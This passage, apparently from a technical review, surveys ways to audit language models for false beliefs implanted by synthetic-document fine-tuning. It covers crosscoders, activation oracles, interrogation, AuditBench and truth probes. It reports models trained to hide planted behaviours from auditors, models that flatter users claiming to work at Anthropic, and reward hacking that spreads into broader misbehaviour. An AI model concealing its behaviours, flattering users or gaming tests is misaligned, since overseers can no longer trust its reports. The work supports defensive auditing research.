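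An auditor without a reference model could therefore compare a suspect model with one from another company, though Jiralerspong and Bricken did not test this on implanted claims. The comparison would also reveal every other difference between the two models, which might make a single false belief about cakes hard to spot.

### Delta-Crosscoder on two false claims

Crosscoders have particular trouble with narrow fine-tuning. Implanting a false claim about cakes changes few activations in ordinary text, and usually only slightly, so a feature for the claim hardly improves the reconstruction. BatchTopK limits how many features can be active, and the ones it keeps are those that both models use all the time. *Delta-Crosscoder* (March 2026) changes the training in three ways to correct this.

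It sets aside 20% of the features as shared and leaves the other 80% for differences between the models. It also adds a term to the loss that requires the second group to predict the activation difference $\delta = h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{ref}}$ without help from the shared features:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert \delta - \sum_{j\,\notin\,\text{shared}} f_j\,\big(d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{ref}}\big)\Big\rVert^2.$$

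A feature with the same direction in both models contributes nothing to this sum, so the term rewards features whose directions differ. The third change is to the training text. The researchers took 200,000 general prompts, had the reference model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model the other half, and ran both models on all the answers. If fine-tuning has changed how a model answers, these answers reflect the change more than web pages do.

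The researchers tested the method on ten models. In each, they examined the three features with the highest $R_j$ by steering with them and reading the texts that activated them most. Two of the models were versions of Llama 3.2 with false claims implanted by SDF, and in both, a single feature accounted for most of the effect.

| | Cake claim | Kansas claim |
|---|---|---|
| Words from the texts that activate the feature most | "cake", "temperature", "450", "butter", "freezing" | "abortion", "Kansas", "majority", "margin", "turnout" |
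| Effect of steering the fine-tuned model on unrelated prompts | It talks about oven temperature and cooling | It says that voters approved the amendment |
| Effect of steering the reference model when asked about the claim | It goes from rejecting 450 °F to endorsing it | It goes from rejecting the false result to endorsing it |
| Other crosscoders that found a usable feature | None of three | One of three |

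The word "450" is more specific than anything in the printed ADL results for the Gemma cake model. But the crosscoder's training data included the fine-tuning documents by default, so the texts that activated the feature most may have been the cake documents, which an auditor who had them could read directly.

For the Kansas model, the researchers also trained a crosscoder without the fine-tuning documents, and it still found the feature. They report no such run for the cake model, so it is unclear whether the method would find "450" in a real audit. The steering results for the Kansas model were less tidy, because it still claimed that the amendment had passed when they subtracted the feature.

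Of the other eight models, six had learned harmful advice, one a secret word and one a preference for cats. Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant feature in all eight, though steering with the cat feature had weak and inconsistent effects. The best of the other crosscoders succeeded with six of the ten models.

As a check for false alarms, the researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B with an identical copy. Every feature in the group reserved for differences had an $R_j$ between 0.492 and 0.506, so none falsely indicated a difference. However, the researchers did not try the method on a model trained on accurate baking advice.

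### Asking a model about activations

Someone still has to label the features and work out what they imply. An activation oracle answers in ordinary language. The auditor runs the suspect model on some text, copies its activations into the oracle and types a question about them.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built each oracle by fine-tuning a copy of the model whose activations it would read. Its prompt contains one placeholder token for each activation, followed by the question. After the oracle's second layer, they add the suspect model's activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at the placeholder:

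$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The scaling makes the added vector as long as $h$, whatever the length of $v$. The oracle can therefore accept vectors from different layers, and activation differences as well as activations. But the scaling also removes information about how large a difference was, so an auditor should measure its length separately.

Training used about a million examples of three kinds, with known answers:

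| Task | Examples | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the text before or after the activations | 600,000 | What are the next ten tokens? |
| Classify the text | 336,000 | Is this statement true? |
| Describe the model's instructions | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? |

The oracles were trained only on activations from the original model, so using one to read a fine-tuned model depends on the two models still representing things in much the same way. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took about ten hours on a single H100, a high-end AI chip.

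Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on facts about invented people, which is the closest they came to testing them on false claims implanted with SDF. They wrote 500 biographies and interviews for each of 100 fictional characters and trained models on these texts. They then ran the models on a sentence that gave only a name, such as "My name is Maria Silva", and asked the oracle for that person's favourite food, sport or country of origin. The sentence contained none of this, so the answer had to come from what the model had learned.

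Oracles for three open models answered about 14% of these questions correctly, compared with about 5% for copies of the models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The fine-tuned open models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions correctly, so asking the model directly worked much better here. The oracle also had a lot of help, because the researchers knew which people and attributes to ask about. An auditor looking for an unknown claim wouldn't know either.

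The same study also gave oracles activation differences. It used six models trained to give harmful advice on money, extreme sports or medicine. Half of their training data was ordinary chat. The researchers ran each model and its reference model on an unrelated request, subtracted the activations, and asked the oracle what was happening in the text. An agent that read ten of the oracle's answers averaged grade 2, which means it identified only the rough subject. This was about the same as with ADL.

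Two published tests come closer to implanted beliefs. In *AuditBench*, oracles were among the best of the methods that read or change activations, particularly on some of the models trained on synthetic documents. Szablewski and colleagues used oracles on cake models and found that the scores varied greatly with how each model had been trained. They got little usable signal from SAEs.

Oracles also give answers when the activations don't contain one, because they were never trained to express doubt. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reduced this problem but did not solve it. They wrote better training questions, supplied activations from five adjacent layers instead of one, and strengthened the added vectors. The score on their own benchmark, where 0 is chance, rose from 0.24 to 0.44.

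The researchers also recommend asking the oracle the same question several times. In a test with secret words, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, it was right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of cases met this threshold. An auditor can use repetition to decide which of an oracle's claims to follow up.

Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often answered "No" to yes-or-no questions, whatever the question. In a test of whether a model was flattering the user, the oracle was right half the time, no better than chance. But the difference between its "Yes" and "No" logits still separated flattering from non-flattering cases fairly well. A plain "No" from an oracle is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't learned something false.

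### A baking feature is not a belief about 450 °F

An active baking feature shows only that the model is representing something about baking, and the same feature would probably be active in the original model when it reads a recipe. Even a more specific feature, such as one for very hot ovens, could be active while the model reads "never bake a cake at 450 °F", because a model can represent a claim that it rejects.

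The false belief may instead lie in how the model gets from one feature to another. Two models could have identical features for cakes, 350 °F and 450 °F, and differ only in which temperature feature activates after the words "Preheat the oven for your cake to". An auditor could look for this by comparing feature activations where the model must supply the number. But an auditor who knows to check there already suspects oven temperatures, and could more simply compare the logits for "350" and "450".

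In practice, too, a method often identifies the subject without identifying the claim. The agent that missed the cheating in *AuditBench* had been shown a feature for programming problems. ADL had the same problem with the cake models when Brzozowski and colleagues graded it on specific facts.

Delta-Crosscoder's steering experiment is the best evidence that a feature can represent a claim as well as a subject. If the feature represented only baking, strengthening it should not change the reference model's answer about 450 °F. But the question asked whether professional bakers recommend that temperature, so a feature that made the model agree with any advice attributed to bakers would have had the same effect. Asking about 250 °F as well could have ruled this out, but the paper reports no such control.

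The experiment also shows that finding such a feature isn't enough, because a model can have the means to represent a false claim as true without believing it. The reference model rejected the claim until the researchers added the direction, and then responded as the fine-tuned model did. The auditor needs to know whether the feature becomes active on its own when someone asks about cakes, and whether removing it changes the answer.

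An auditor could test for the implanted belief by running the cake model on "Cakes should be baked at 450 °F" and asking an activation oracle whether the statement is true, since the oracle's training included questions of this kind. The answer may not reflect the cake model's belief, because the oracle may reconstruct the sentence from the activations and judge it from its own knowledge, a problem researchers call text inversion. The oracle is a copy of the original model with some extra training, so it presumably retains the knowledge that 350 °F is correct. It could then answer "No" even if the belief in 450 °F is firmly implanted in the cake model.

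Running the reference model on the same sentence would help, because the sentence alone could not cause a difference between the oracle's two answers. Karvonen and colleagues report no such test on an implanted claim.

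## Questioning the model

Many auditors can't read a model's activations and have to work with its answers. Unlike lists of words or features, answers come in whole sentences, so they can state an implanted claim outright, as when a model recommends baking a cake at 450 °F. But it is hard for an auditor to steer the model to the right subject without knowing what that subject is.

The least directed approach is to ask about many topics and wait for the implanted subject to come up, which may bring false details with it. In one example from Slocum and colleagues, a user asks how to make committee scenes moving in a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson. In the suggested scene, a character called Dr. Rodriguez, whose sister died of ALS, reads that Relyvrio slowed patients' decline by 37%, a figure from the implanted story. Such slips are much rarer when the developer mixes web pages into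 the training data and uses a masked prefix, so an auditor might read a great many answers before seeing one.

### Asking the model what it learned

A more direct approach is to ask the model. Slocum and colleagues told their models that they had recently been fine-tuned on false information and asked what that information might be. They counted an answer as a success if it contained specific details about the implanted claim.

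One model trained on the Relyvrio claim replied that it couldn't be sure without more details, then listed areas where errors are common. The first was new medical research, with Relyvrio as the example, and the second was technical specifications, such as chip designs. The reply named the right drug but didn't identify the false claim about it, and an auditor would have had no reason to investigate the first area before the second.

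Models trained only on synthetic documents could identify some of the implanted claims in this way. Models whose training also used web pages and the masked prefix could barely do so.

A model that correctly names the subject of the false information is probably naming the most salient subject it learned recently, whether or not it recognises the claim as false. As mentioned earlier, the models named the subject about as often when the researchers said that the recent training had been on *true* information. A model that recognised the claim as false should name the subject more often when asked about false information, and a model that believed the claim should name it more often when asked about true information.

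The question therefore helps to find a subject but not to judge it. The model may still represent the claim as false somewhere in its activations, but the similar rates show that any such representation has little effect on these answers.

In tests by Slocum and colleagues, fine-tuned models had difficulty naming the implanted claim in a single reply, but follow-up questions could lead them to it. A second language model talked to the fine-tuned one for four turns, with instructions to help it work out what it had been taught. The second model didn't know the subject, so it couldn't give the answer away. The follow-up questions probably helped because a first reply often contains several candidates, and the second model can ask for details about each.

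### Asking for surprising beliefs

An investigator can also ask a question that doesn't mention fine-tuning. When Slocum and colleagues asked models whether they had any surprising or unconventional beliefs, the models often identified the implanted claim.

This happens because the model that wrote the fine-tuning documents tended to present each claim as a remarkable finding. Words expressing surprise appear in those documents far more often than in ordinary web text. The fine-tuned model therefore learned both the claim and its association with words like "surprising", so a question containing such a word makes it more likely to mention the claim.

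An auditor should ask this question, since it takes almost no effort and doesn't require guessing the subject of the implanted belief. But it relies on the document writer's habit of presenting the implanted claim as remarkable. A developer can prevent this by telling the writer to treat the claim as unremarkable, and Slocum and colleagues recommend that researchers who build test models do so. Someone implanting a falsehood in a public model could do the same. The question could also bring up a true claim if the training documents had heavily emphasized it.

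### Challenging a suspected claim

Once one of these questions leads the auditor to suspect a particular claim, the obvious next step is to challenge the model on it and see whether it retracts the claim. As the first section described, models often retract claims that contradict basic knowledge when challenged, but mostly stick to more plausible ones.

One model had been fine-tuned to believe that Kansas voters approved the 2022 amendment removing abortion rights, with 52% in favor and 48% against. (In reality, 59% voted against it.) Slocum and colleagues warned the model that its fine-tuning had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense. It replied that "according to verified information" the amendment had passed. They then showed it a passage containing the claim, said that another model with some false beliefs had written it, and asked exactly what was wrong. The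 model objected to a detail about a six-week abortion ban after the vote, gave a confused account of whether the ban had been blocked, and repeated that the amendment had passed.

Other forms of pressure worked no better. Pointing out facts that contradict the claim mostly produced vague replies about the need for a "nuanced understanding". Padding the question with up to ten distracting clauses made no difference, and neither did asking in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean, although the training documents were all in English.

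The debates are a weaker test than they sound. In the Kansas debate, the opposing model spent its turns arguing that such a narrow margin was unlikely to have had such quick legal effects. In response, the fine-tuned model could easily agree that the matter was complex and still keep its claim. Bluntly stating the real result and citing a source might have worked better.

Evidence from a source does sway these models. When the researchers made it look as though a web search had returned a detailed account of the truth, belief in the implanted claims fell substantially. But a search result supporting the false claim had a similar pull on the original model, which had never been trained on that claim. If a model changes its answer after an auditor shows it an encyclopedia article, the auditor learns that the model defers to documents, but not much about where its earlier answer came from.

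Making Qwen3-32B reason for longer before answering didn't consistently weaken the beliefs either. The researchers tried four methods: asking for up to 30 steps, asking for deeper analysis, telling it to imagine having anything from five seconds to a full working day, and forcing it to reason for an exact number of tokens. The model changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious claims but towards the falsehood on more plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training may not teach models to question what they already believe, in which case a future model could behave differently.

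These tests are of limited use to an auditor because ordinary knowledge passes them too. A normal model that recommends 350 °F should also keep recommending it when challenged, so persistence is not evidence of tampering. Abandoning a claim is more informative. If a model relies on a claim in one task and rejects it in another, as the one trained on the false law of gravity did, it may have been tampered with, though models also contradict themselves for other reasons.

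Challenging the model helps distinguish a trained belief from one supplied by a system prompt that the customer can't see. When warned, the Kansas model that had the false claim only in its prompt dropped it at once and gave the correct result. Sutradhar and Roger found a similar difference with a milder challenge, in which the user asks whether the model is sure and then says that authoritative sources disagree. Models trained on a claim kept it more often than models that were only given it in the prompt.

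Firm answers can also overstate how deeply training has changed a model. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as acceptable. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a test to get a high score without doing the task. The model then described reward hacking favourably, including under adversarial prompts and in debate. The researchers next trained it on coding problems it could pass only by cheating. Models that learn to cheat this way often start to misbehave more broadly, but one might expect a model that saw nothing wrong with cheating to avoid this.

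The implanted belief did not prevent the broader misbehaviour. The model's misalignment scores after training ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. An instruction during the coding training that also said cheating was fine did prevent it. This implanted belief is closer to a value than to a fact about ovens, so the result may not carry over. But it suggests that a model can pass every test in an interview even though the belief doesn't affect its behaviour as a real one would.

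### Comparing two models' answers

If an auditor can question both the suspect model and its reference model, a program can put the same questions to both and look for consistent differences, so the auditor doesn't have to spot odd answers unaided. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, using 1,000 real user requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

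1. Both models answer every request.
2. A language model lists the notable differences between each pair of answers.
3. The program converts these differences into vectors that reflect their meaning, and groups similar ones.
4. A language model summarises each group as one hypothesis, such as "model A gives riskier advice".

A language model then judges each hypothesis $h$ on $n = 500$ new requests. For request $i$, the verdict $J_i$ is 1 if the behaviour appears more in the model that $h$ names, −1 if it appears more in the other model, and 0 if it appears in neither. Two numbers summarise the verdicts:

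$$\text{frequency} = \frac{\#\{i : J_i \neq 0\}}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{\#\{i : J_i = 1\}}{\#\{i : J_i \neq 0\}}.$$

The first model tested was a version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained to give risky financial advice. The method found that this model gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. The difference appeared in only 17 of the 500 requests (a frequency of 3.4%), but always in the fine-tuned model (an accuracy of 100%). Reporting the two numbers separately matters for an auditor because a single combined score could easily hide a rare difference that always appears in the same model.

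The second test was a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. The method failed to detect this, and so did an alternative that used a sparse autoencoder to describe the answers. Both showed instead that the fine-tuned model wrote shorter and less detailed answers. Kempf and colleagues rechecked the data and found that the model had never stated the assumption. Few of the requests gave the model an occasion to reveal it, and even then it rarely did, so no analysis of the answers could have found it.

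An auditor would probably miss the cake claim in the same way. If two of the 1,000 requests were for cake recipes, the two models might give different oven temperatures both times, but two differences are too few to show a pattern. The auditor could improve the odds with a set of requests about cooking, but would first have to suspect that the implanted belief was about cooking.

The method also found differences that nobody had planted. One hypothesis was that the Gemma model made more factual errors. The judge saw this difference in 26.5% of requests, with an accuracy of 72%. Kempf and colleagues regard such a general decline as a side effect of the fine-tuning. It may make a planted falsehood hard to find among the many accidental ones.

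### What helped in AuditBench

*AuditBench*, the set of 56 models with hidden behaviours from the previous section, provides the broadest comparison of ways to question a model. At first the models readily disclosed their behaviours when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. They collected conversations in which a model had disclosed its behaviour and had another model rewrite the answers. They trained half of the models only on the rewritten answers. For the other half, they used a method called KTO to train on the original disclosures as well, as examples of what to avoid, and these models were better at concealing their behaviours.

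The auditing agent could always chat with the suspect model and set its system prompt. The researchers then added one tool at a time. Three of the tools change the form of the conversation:

- Prefilling lets the agent write the first words of the model's answer.
- User sampling has the model write the user's next message instead of its own.
- Text completion drops the chat format and has the model continue a piece of raw text.

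| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs in which the agent found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of test conversations by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, used by hand | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Prefilling in batches | 51.6% |
| User sampling in batches | 53.2% |
| Text completion in batches | 58.0% |

In the batch versions, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, with an optional hint from the agent, and the agent receives all the results together. This helped a lot, mainly because the agent rarely used the tools when it had to write the inputs itself. In two thirds of the runs that offered manual text completion, the agent never used it. All three batch tools also outperformed every tool that reads or changes activations.

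User sampling can expose a hidden behaviour that an auditor would be unlikely to think of testing. For example, some models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and treated everyone else normally. When these models wrote the user's side of a conversation, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up on that clue. Among models that had not been through KTO, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the one trained on synthetic documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on example conversations. It rarely found the behaviour through ordinary chat.

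A tool can also make an auditor's results worse. With the Petri summaries, the agent got better at noticing that a model deferred to users who were wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but worse at noticing a strong concern for animals (37 of 64, down from 60). It used its questions to follow up on ideas from the summaries and explored less. Steering the models towards honesty hurt results more, reducing the success rate to 22.3%, partly because steered models reported faults they didn't have.

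The models' training affected success rates at least as much as the choice of tool. Batch text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models trained on synthetic documents, and in 82.6% after KTO. On models trained on example conversations, the tools' gains over ordinary chat were modest. After KTO, no tool beat ordinary chat on these models by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse.

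Sheshadri and colleagues point out that text completion matches the format of the synthetic documents. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own supposed behaviour can write another one, while a model trained only to perform the behaviour has less to draw on because it has never read a description of it. This is encouraging for detecting beliefs implanted with SDF, and it fits Brzozowski and colleagues' success with nearly empty prompts. But the same falsehood could be taught through synthetic chats, which Slocum and colleagues found implant beliefs about as well as documents do, provided that the model trains on the user's messages as well as the answers.

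The success rates also overstate how well the agent would detect tampering. It knew that each model had a planted behaviour, it had ten guesses, and the set included no unmodified models to test for false alarms. These tools don't require access to the weights, but users must be able to write the start of an answer or turn off the chat format, which many commercial services don't allow.

An auditor who has the weights can also train the model to describe itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have known behaviours, then trained one small add-on, an adapter, that makes any of the copies describe its own. With the adapter attached, the public model with 52 false beliefs about reward models reported having 16 of the related behaviours, compared with 2 without it. On *AuditBench*, the agent with this adapter succeeded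 in 59% of runs, against 53% for the next-best tool in Shenoy and colleagues' comparison. The lead may be smaller now, since Sheshadri and colleagues have corrected an error in their KTO data, retrained the affected models and reported 58.0% for text completion.

The adapter also produces false reports. In tests on *AuditBench* models that were not hiding their abilities, 15.8% of answers reported that they were. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that the adapter missed some of their seven implanted behaviours completely and consistently reported wrong ones instead. Their own adapter detected all seven with about half as many false reports, but it needs the data that the model was fine-tuned on, which an auditor could read directly.

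### The search problem

A question exposes an implanted claim only if it touches the subject, the model answers with the falsehood, and the auditor notices that the answer is wrong. Call the chance of the first $q$, of the second $b$ and of the third $r$. If an auditor asks $N$ unrelated questions, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - q\,b\,r)^N.$$

Suppose one question in 10,000 touches the subject, the model always gives the false answer, and the auditor always spots it. An auditor who asked 1,000 questions would then have about a 10% chance of finding the claim, and would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. If the auditor recognised the error only half the time, a 95% chance would take about 60,000. These numbers are invented, but they help show why 50 prompts did so little for the agent without activation data in the ADL experiments. That agent found even the rough subject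 for only 39% of the test models.

The methods that worked best in this section all raise $q$. Asking about surprising beliefs, user sampling and text completion all leave the subject open, and a narrowly trained model tends to produce text about the subject it was trained on. Like ADL, these methods therefore depend on the implanted claim's salience, so a developer who lowers it weakens them all.

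None of them raises $r$. Almost anyone would question a cake recipe at 450 °F, but an auditor could read some implanted claims without questioning them. For example, Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim that Jedek, a language of Peninsular Malaysia, died out in March 2022 with its last speaker. Checking every factual statement against other models or reference works would help, but ordinary mistakes would produce many false leads.

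An auditor can also ask about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, which the model shouldn't know about. When Slocum and colleagues did this, the original model declined to answer about 50% of the time, on the grounds that the events were too recent, while the fine-tuned models declined about 20% of the time. A confident answer is therefore slightly suspicious, whether or not the auditor knows the truth. It is only weak evidence because the original model also answered about half of the questions, and legitimate updates add recent knowledge too.

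Sutradhar and Roger report a side effect that might reveal SDF even if an auditor asks nothing about the implanted subject. They asked models whether various things were real or fictional and measured the probability of the answer "real". The list mixed real things with famous fictions, such as Hogwarts, and things the researchers had invented, such as a mineral called orrenite. Models trained by ordinary SDF on a single false claim became worse at telling the real things from the others. An auditor with a reference model and access to next-token probabilities could run this test in minutes. A positive result would show at most that something had damaged the model's ability to distinguish real things from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger measured this damage without trying to use it for detection, so how often harmless fine-tuning does the same is an open question.

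## Telling implanted falsehoods from ordinary knowledge inside one model

An auditor who suspects a particular claim but has no reference model can still examine the suspect model's activations. These might represent an implanted claim, such as "cakes bake at 450 °F", differently from what the model learned in its original training, even when the model answers questions about both with equal confidence. Most attempts to find such a difference use truth probes.

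### How a truth probe works

To train a truth probe, researchers run the model on statements they already know to be true or false and record the activation $a$ at the last token in one layer. They then look for a direction $w$ along which true statements score higher than false ones, and convert the score into a probability:

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(w\cdot a + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},$$

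where $b$ is a constant that sets the dividing line. Logistic regression chooses the $w$ and $b$ that make the known labels most probable. A mass-mean probe simply subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones, $w = \mu_T - \mu_F$.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with averages of (2, 1) for true statements and (0, 1) for false ones. Then $w$ is (2, 0), and $b = -2$ puts the dividing line halfway between the averages. A new statement with activation (1.8, 3.0) scores 1.6, which corresponds to an 83% probability that it is true. The second number doesn't affect the score because its average was the same for true and false statements.

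After implanting the false claim in Llama 3.3 70B, Slocum and colleagues trained their standard probe on the model's layer 35 by logistic regression. The 200 training statements came from questions about what kind of thing something is, for example whether a former Colombian airline is a company or an artist. To check that the probe had learned something general, they confirmed that it also worked on other sets of simple true and false statements.

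They then took questions about the implanted claim that had one true and one false option, and turned each option into a statement. An implanted claim counted as a success only if the probe labelled the false statement true and the true statement false. The probe usually did this for most claims outside the egregious class. So the fine-tuned model represents the new claim as true and the fact it displaced as false.

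The result is less clear for statements written as conversations. The probe got fewer of these backwards, but it also made many errors with them on the original model, so it may not work well on that format.

A standard truth probe is a poor detector of implanted beliefs because it usually agrees with the model's answers. An auditor could look for cases where the probe and the model disagree, such as when the model recommends 450 °F and the probe labels that temperature as false. But these would mostly be egregious claims, which the auditor could recognise without a probe.

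Sutradhar and Roger reached a similar result without training a classifier on labelled statements. They used the J-lens, which translates middle-layer activations into words, on versions of Qwen3-8B. They placed a claim in the system prompt and, just after the model had read it, counted how many of the lens's top ten words expressed falsity, such as "wrong" or "mistaken".

| Model | Claim it reads | Average number of falsity words |
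|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained by SDF on one false claim | That claim | 0.006 |
| Trained by SDF on one false claim | Claims implanted in other models | 0.324 |

Internally, the SDF models still distinguished most falsehoods from true statements, though less strongly than the original model did. They no longer distinguished the falsehood they were trained on from true statements. These results are averages over many claims, so individual claims may be exceptions.

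### Searching for any difference

The standard probe tests whether implanted claims fall on the true side of a line that separates true from false statements on unrelated topics. Slocum and colleagues also tested whether any other line would separate the implanted claims from real knowledge. They call this adversarial probing because the probe can use whichever line best distinguishes the two.

Researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in Llama 3.1 8B, using 40,000 synthetic documents per fact, or 1.6 million in all. They also used 20 facts they had not trained the model on. Each of these 60 facts formed a domain with its own true and false statements. They trained a linear probe on layer 15 to tell true from false in 59 domains and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every domain.

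The labels in this experiment reflect whether each statement is actually true, regardless of what the documents taught. To do well, a probe needs a single direction that marks implanted falsehoods as false and both implanted truths and ordinary knowledge as true. For the cake claim, the probe is trained on 19 other implanted falsehoods and 40 sets of facts, with no statements about cakes.

The probes labelled most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but failed on all the claims about events after the knowledge cutoff and on three of the five about recent events before it. Slocum and colleagues describe these claims as linearly indiscriminable from genuine knowledge, meaning no direction in the activations reliably separates them from true statements.

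That claim is slightly stronger than the experiment supports. With about 80 statements in a domain and 4,096 numbers in each activation, some direction will almost always separate that domain's true statements from its false ones, if only by chance. The direction that failed was learned from the other 59 domains. A probe trained on more implanted claims, or a nonlinear probe, might do better.

A better probe probably wouldn't help with events after the cutoff, though, because the model has no knowledge that contradicts the documents. The published list of claims describes one of these events, an attack on two Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, much as it really happened. The list may be wrong about which version the researchers implanted, but in either case nothing the model learned before its cutoff could show whether the implanted version is true.

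### Recency, surprise and other clues

Without the 20 implanted truths, a probe could succeed just by detecting which claims came from synthetic documents, or which the model had learned last, even if it didn't represent truth at all.

Models carry information about when they learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on six sets of facts, one after another. The facts were about famous people, who were given invented names such as "prickly cyan mouse" so that the model couldn't use what it already knew about them. Afterwards, the average activations for the six sets lay roughly along a line in the order of training. A linear probe could tell names in the first set from names in the last with about 90% accuracy, including names that weren't used to train the probe.

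Further training on all six sets mixed together weakened this signal but did not remove it. After 30 more passes through the data, the probe was still right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Retraining the model on one of the earlier sets moved that set to the recent end of the line.

In the experiment by Slocum and colleagues, the probe can't use recency to pick out the implanted falsehoods, because the model learned the implanted truths in the same way and at the same time. When the researchers left the implanted truths out of the probe's training, the probe got better at detecting false claims about recent events before the cutoff, though two of the five still largely passed as true. The false claims about events after the cutoff all still passed. SDF therefore leaves signs of the training itself in the activations, but a probe that can use these signs still misses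 some implanted claims.

Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what the adversarial probe had learned. They took a mass-mean probe trained on all 60 domains and calculated the dot product of its direction $w$ with each feature's direction $d_j$. A positive score means the feature makes the probe more likely to label a statement true. They then read through the 20 features with the largest absolute scores.

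| What the feature responds to | Score |
|---|---|
| False claims about geography and history | −0.36 |
| Conspiracy theories and unsupported claims | −0.29 |
| Impossible hypotheticals, such as a snail crawling around the moon | −0.26 |
| Cautious or traditional choices | +0.31 |
| True/false and other classification labels | +0.33 |
| Things that are statistically or socially normal | +0.34 |

One would expect a truth probe to use features for false claims and for true/false labels. The feature for conspiracy theories also makes sense, since one of the implanted claims is that Western intelligence agencies invented the Berlin Wall. Features for hypotheticals are more interesting, because they suggest that the model may represent some implanted claims a little like the way it represents things people imagine without believing.

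The features for normality and caution probably reflect the tone of the synthetic documents, which tend to present their claims as surprising. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe picks up this tone. If so, a developer who had the documents written in a flatter style might remove part of what the probe detects without changing how firmly the model holds the claim.

### Why a detectable difference is not disbelief

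The adversarial probe learned to separate truth from falsehood on other subjects, and it labels the cake claim false. That label may not show that the model contains the information that the claim is false, or that the model doesn't really believe the claim, whatever it tells users.

The label that a direction predicts does not establish what information the direction represents. The direction that separates implanted falsehoods from everything else may partly represent surprise, or some other property that the false claims in this experiment happened to share. The implanted truths rule out explanations that apply equally to all synthetic documents, but not those that apply more to documents about false claims. For example, a report that Newton discovered an inverse cube law is likely to sound stranger than a true report, even if the same pipeline wrote both.

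Even a probe that correctly separates truth from falsehood may rely on information that the model doesn't use. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested this on Minerva-7B, where a linear probe separated true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy. The researchers then removed the probe's direction from the model's activations on 25 prompts that the model had answered falsely. If that direction had kept the falsehood in place, removing it should have changed some of the answers, but the true answer came back on none of the prompts. Removing a direction tied to the false answer itself restored the true answer on 11.

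The same inference is just as unreliable when a probe labels an implanted claim *true*. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes probes that failed although the truth was still linearly recoverable from the activations. They failed because they were fitted to examples in which the model complied with a prescribed answer, and such examples don't determine whether a probe should track the truth or the prescribed answer.

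The standard probe for implanted beliefs may have a similar weakness. Its training questions are as easy as telling an airline from an artist, so Llama 3.3 70B presumably gets nearly all of them right. The probe could therefore have learned to recognise the answer the model would give instead of the true answer. If so, the probe labelling 450 °F as true adds little to what we learn by asking the model.

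So neither probe settles whether a model believes an implanted claim. A better test would be to change the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the model's answers and its behaviour in related tasks also change. An auditor looking for tampering could use a reliable mark of unusual training, whatever it represented. The mark matters more for honeypots, because a capable model that knew about SDF might learn to use it too.

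### The auditor has no labelled examples

Slocum and colleagues could train the adversarial probe because they had a list of 40 facts they had implanted in the same model and knew which were false. An auditor with such a list would hardly need the probe. A probe trained only on ordinary facts would be the standard probe, which mostly misses implanted claims.

Research on an older way of changing what models believe suggests a way around this problem. Several methods edit a single fact by calculating a change to particular weights, without synthetic documents. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) proposed the task of detecting such edits and studied it in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with four editing methods. Its classifier received the last layer's activation after a prompt about the fact, the probabilities of the 1,000 most likely next tokens, or both.

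Some edits were easy to detect because they made the model unusually confident. After editing with a method called ROME, a linear projection of the activations could separate edited facts from others. The activations were much harder to separate after editing with two methods that use a trained network to calculate the change. For unknown edits, the researchers suggested that an auditor make known edits to a related model, train the classifier on those, and apply it to the suspect model. The classifier still worked when transferred this way, but the researchers left edits made by fine-tuning to future work.

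An auditor could try the same with SDF by implanting a few dozen true and false facts in another model built on the same base, then using the resulting probe on the suspect model. This would take much more work than editing single facts, and it assumes the auditor's documents resemble the attacker's. If the probe relied on the surprised tone of one set of documents, it might miss a claim taught in a different tone.

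An auditor might be able to judge with less guesswork how recently a model learned a claim. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the earlier training stages also fell in the right order along the direction between the last two. They suggest that someone who can fine-tune a model might recover information about the order of its original training. An auditor could train a copy of the suspect model on two batches of harmless facts, measure the direction between them, and check whether the claim about oven temperatures lies unusually far towards the recent end. The researchers left this to future work, and a legitimate update would also look recent.

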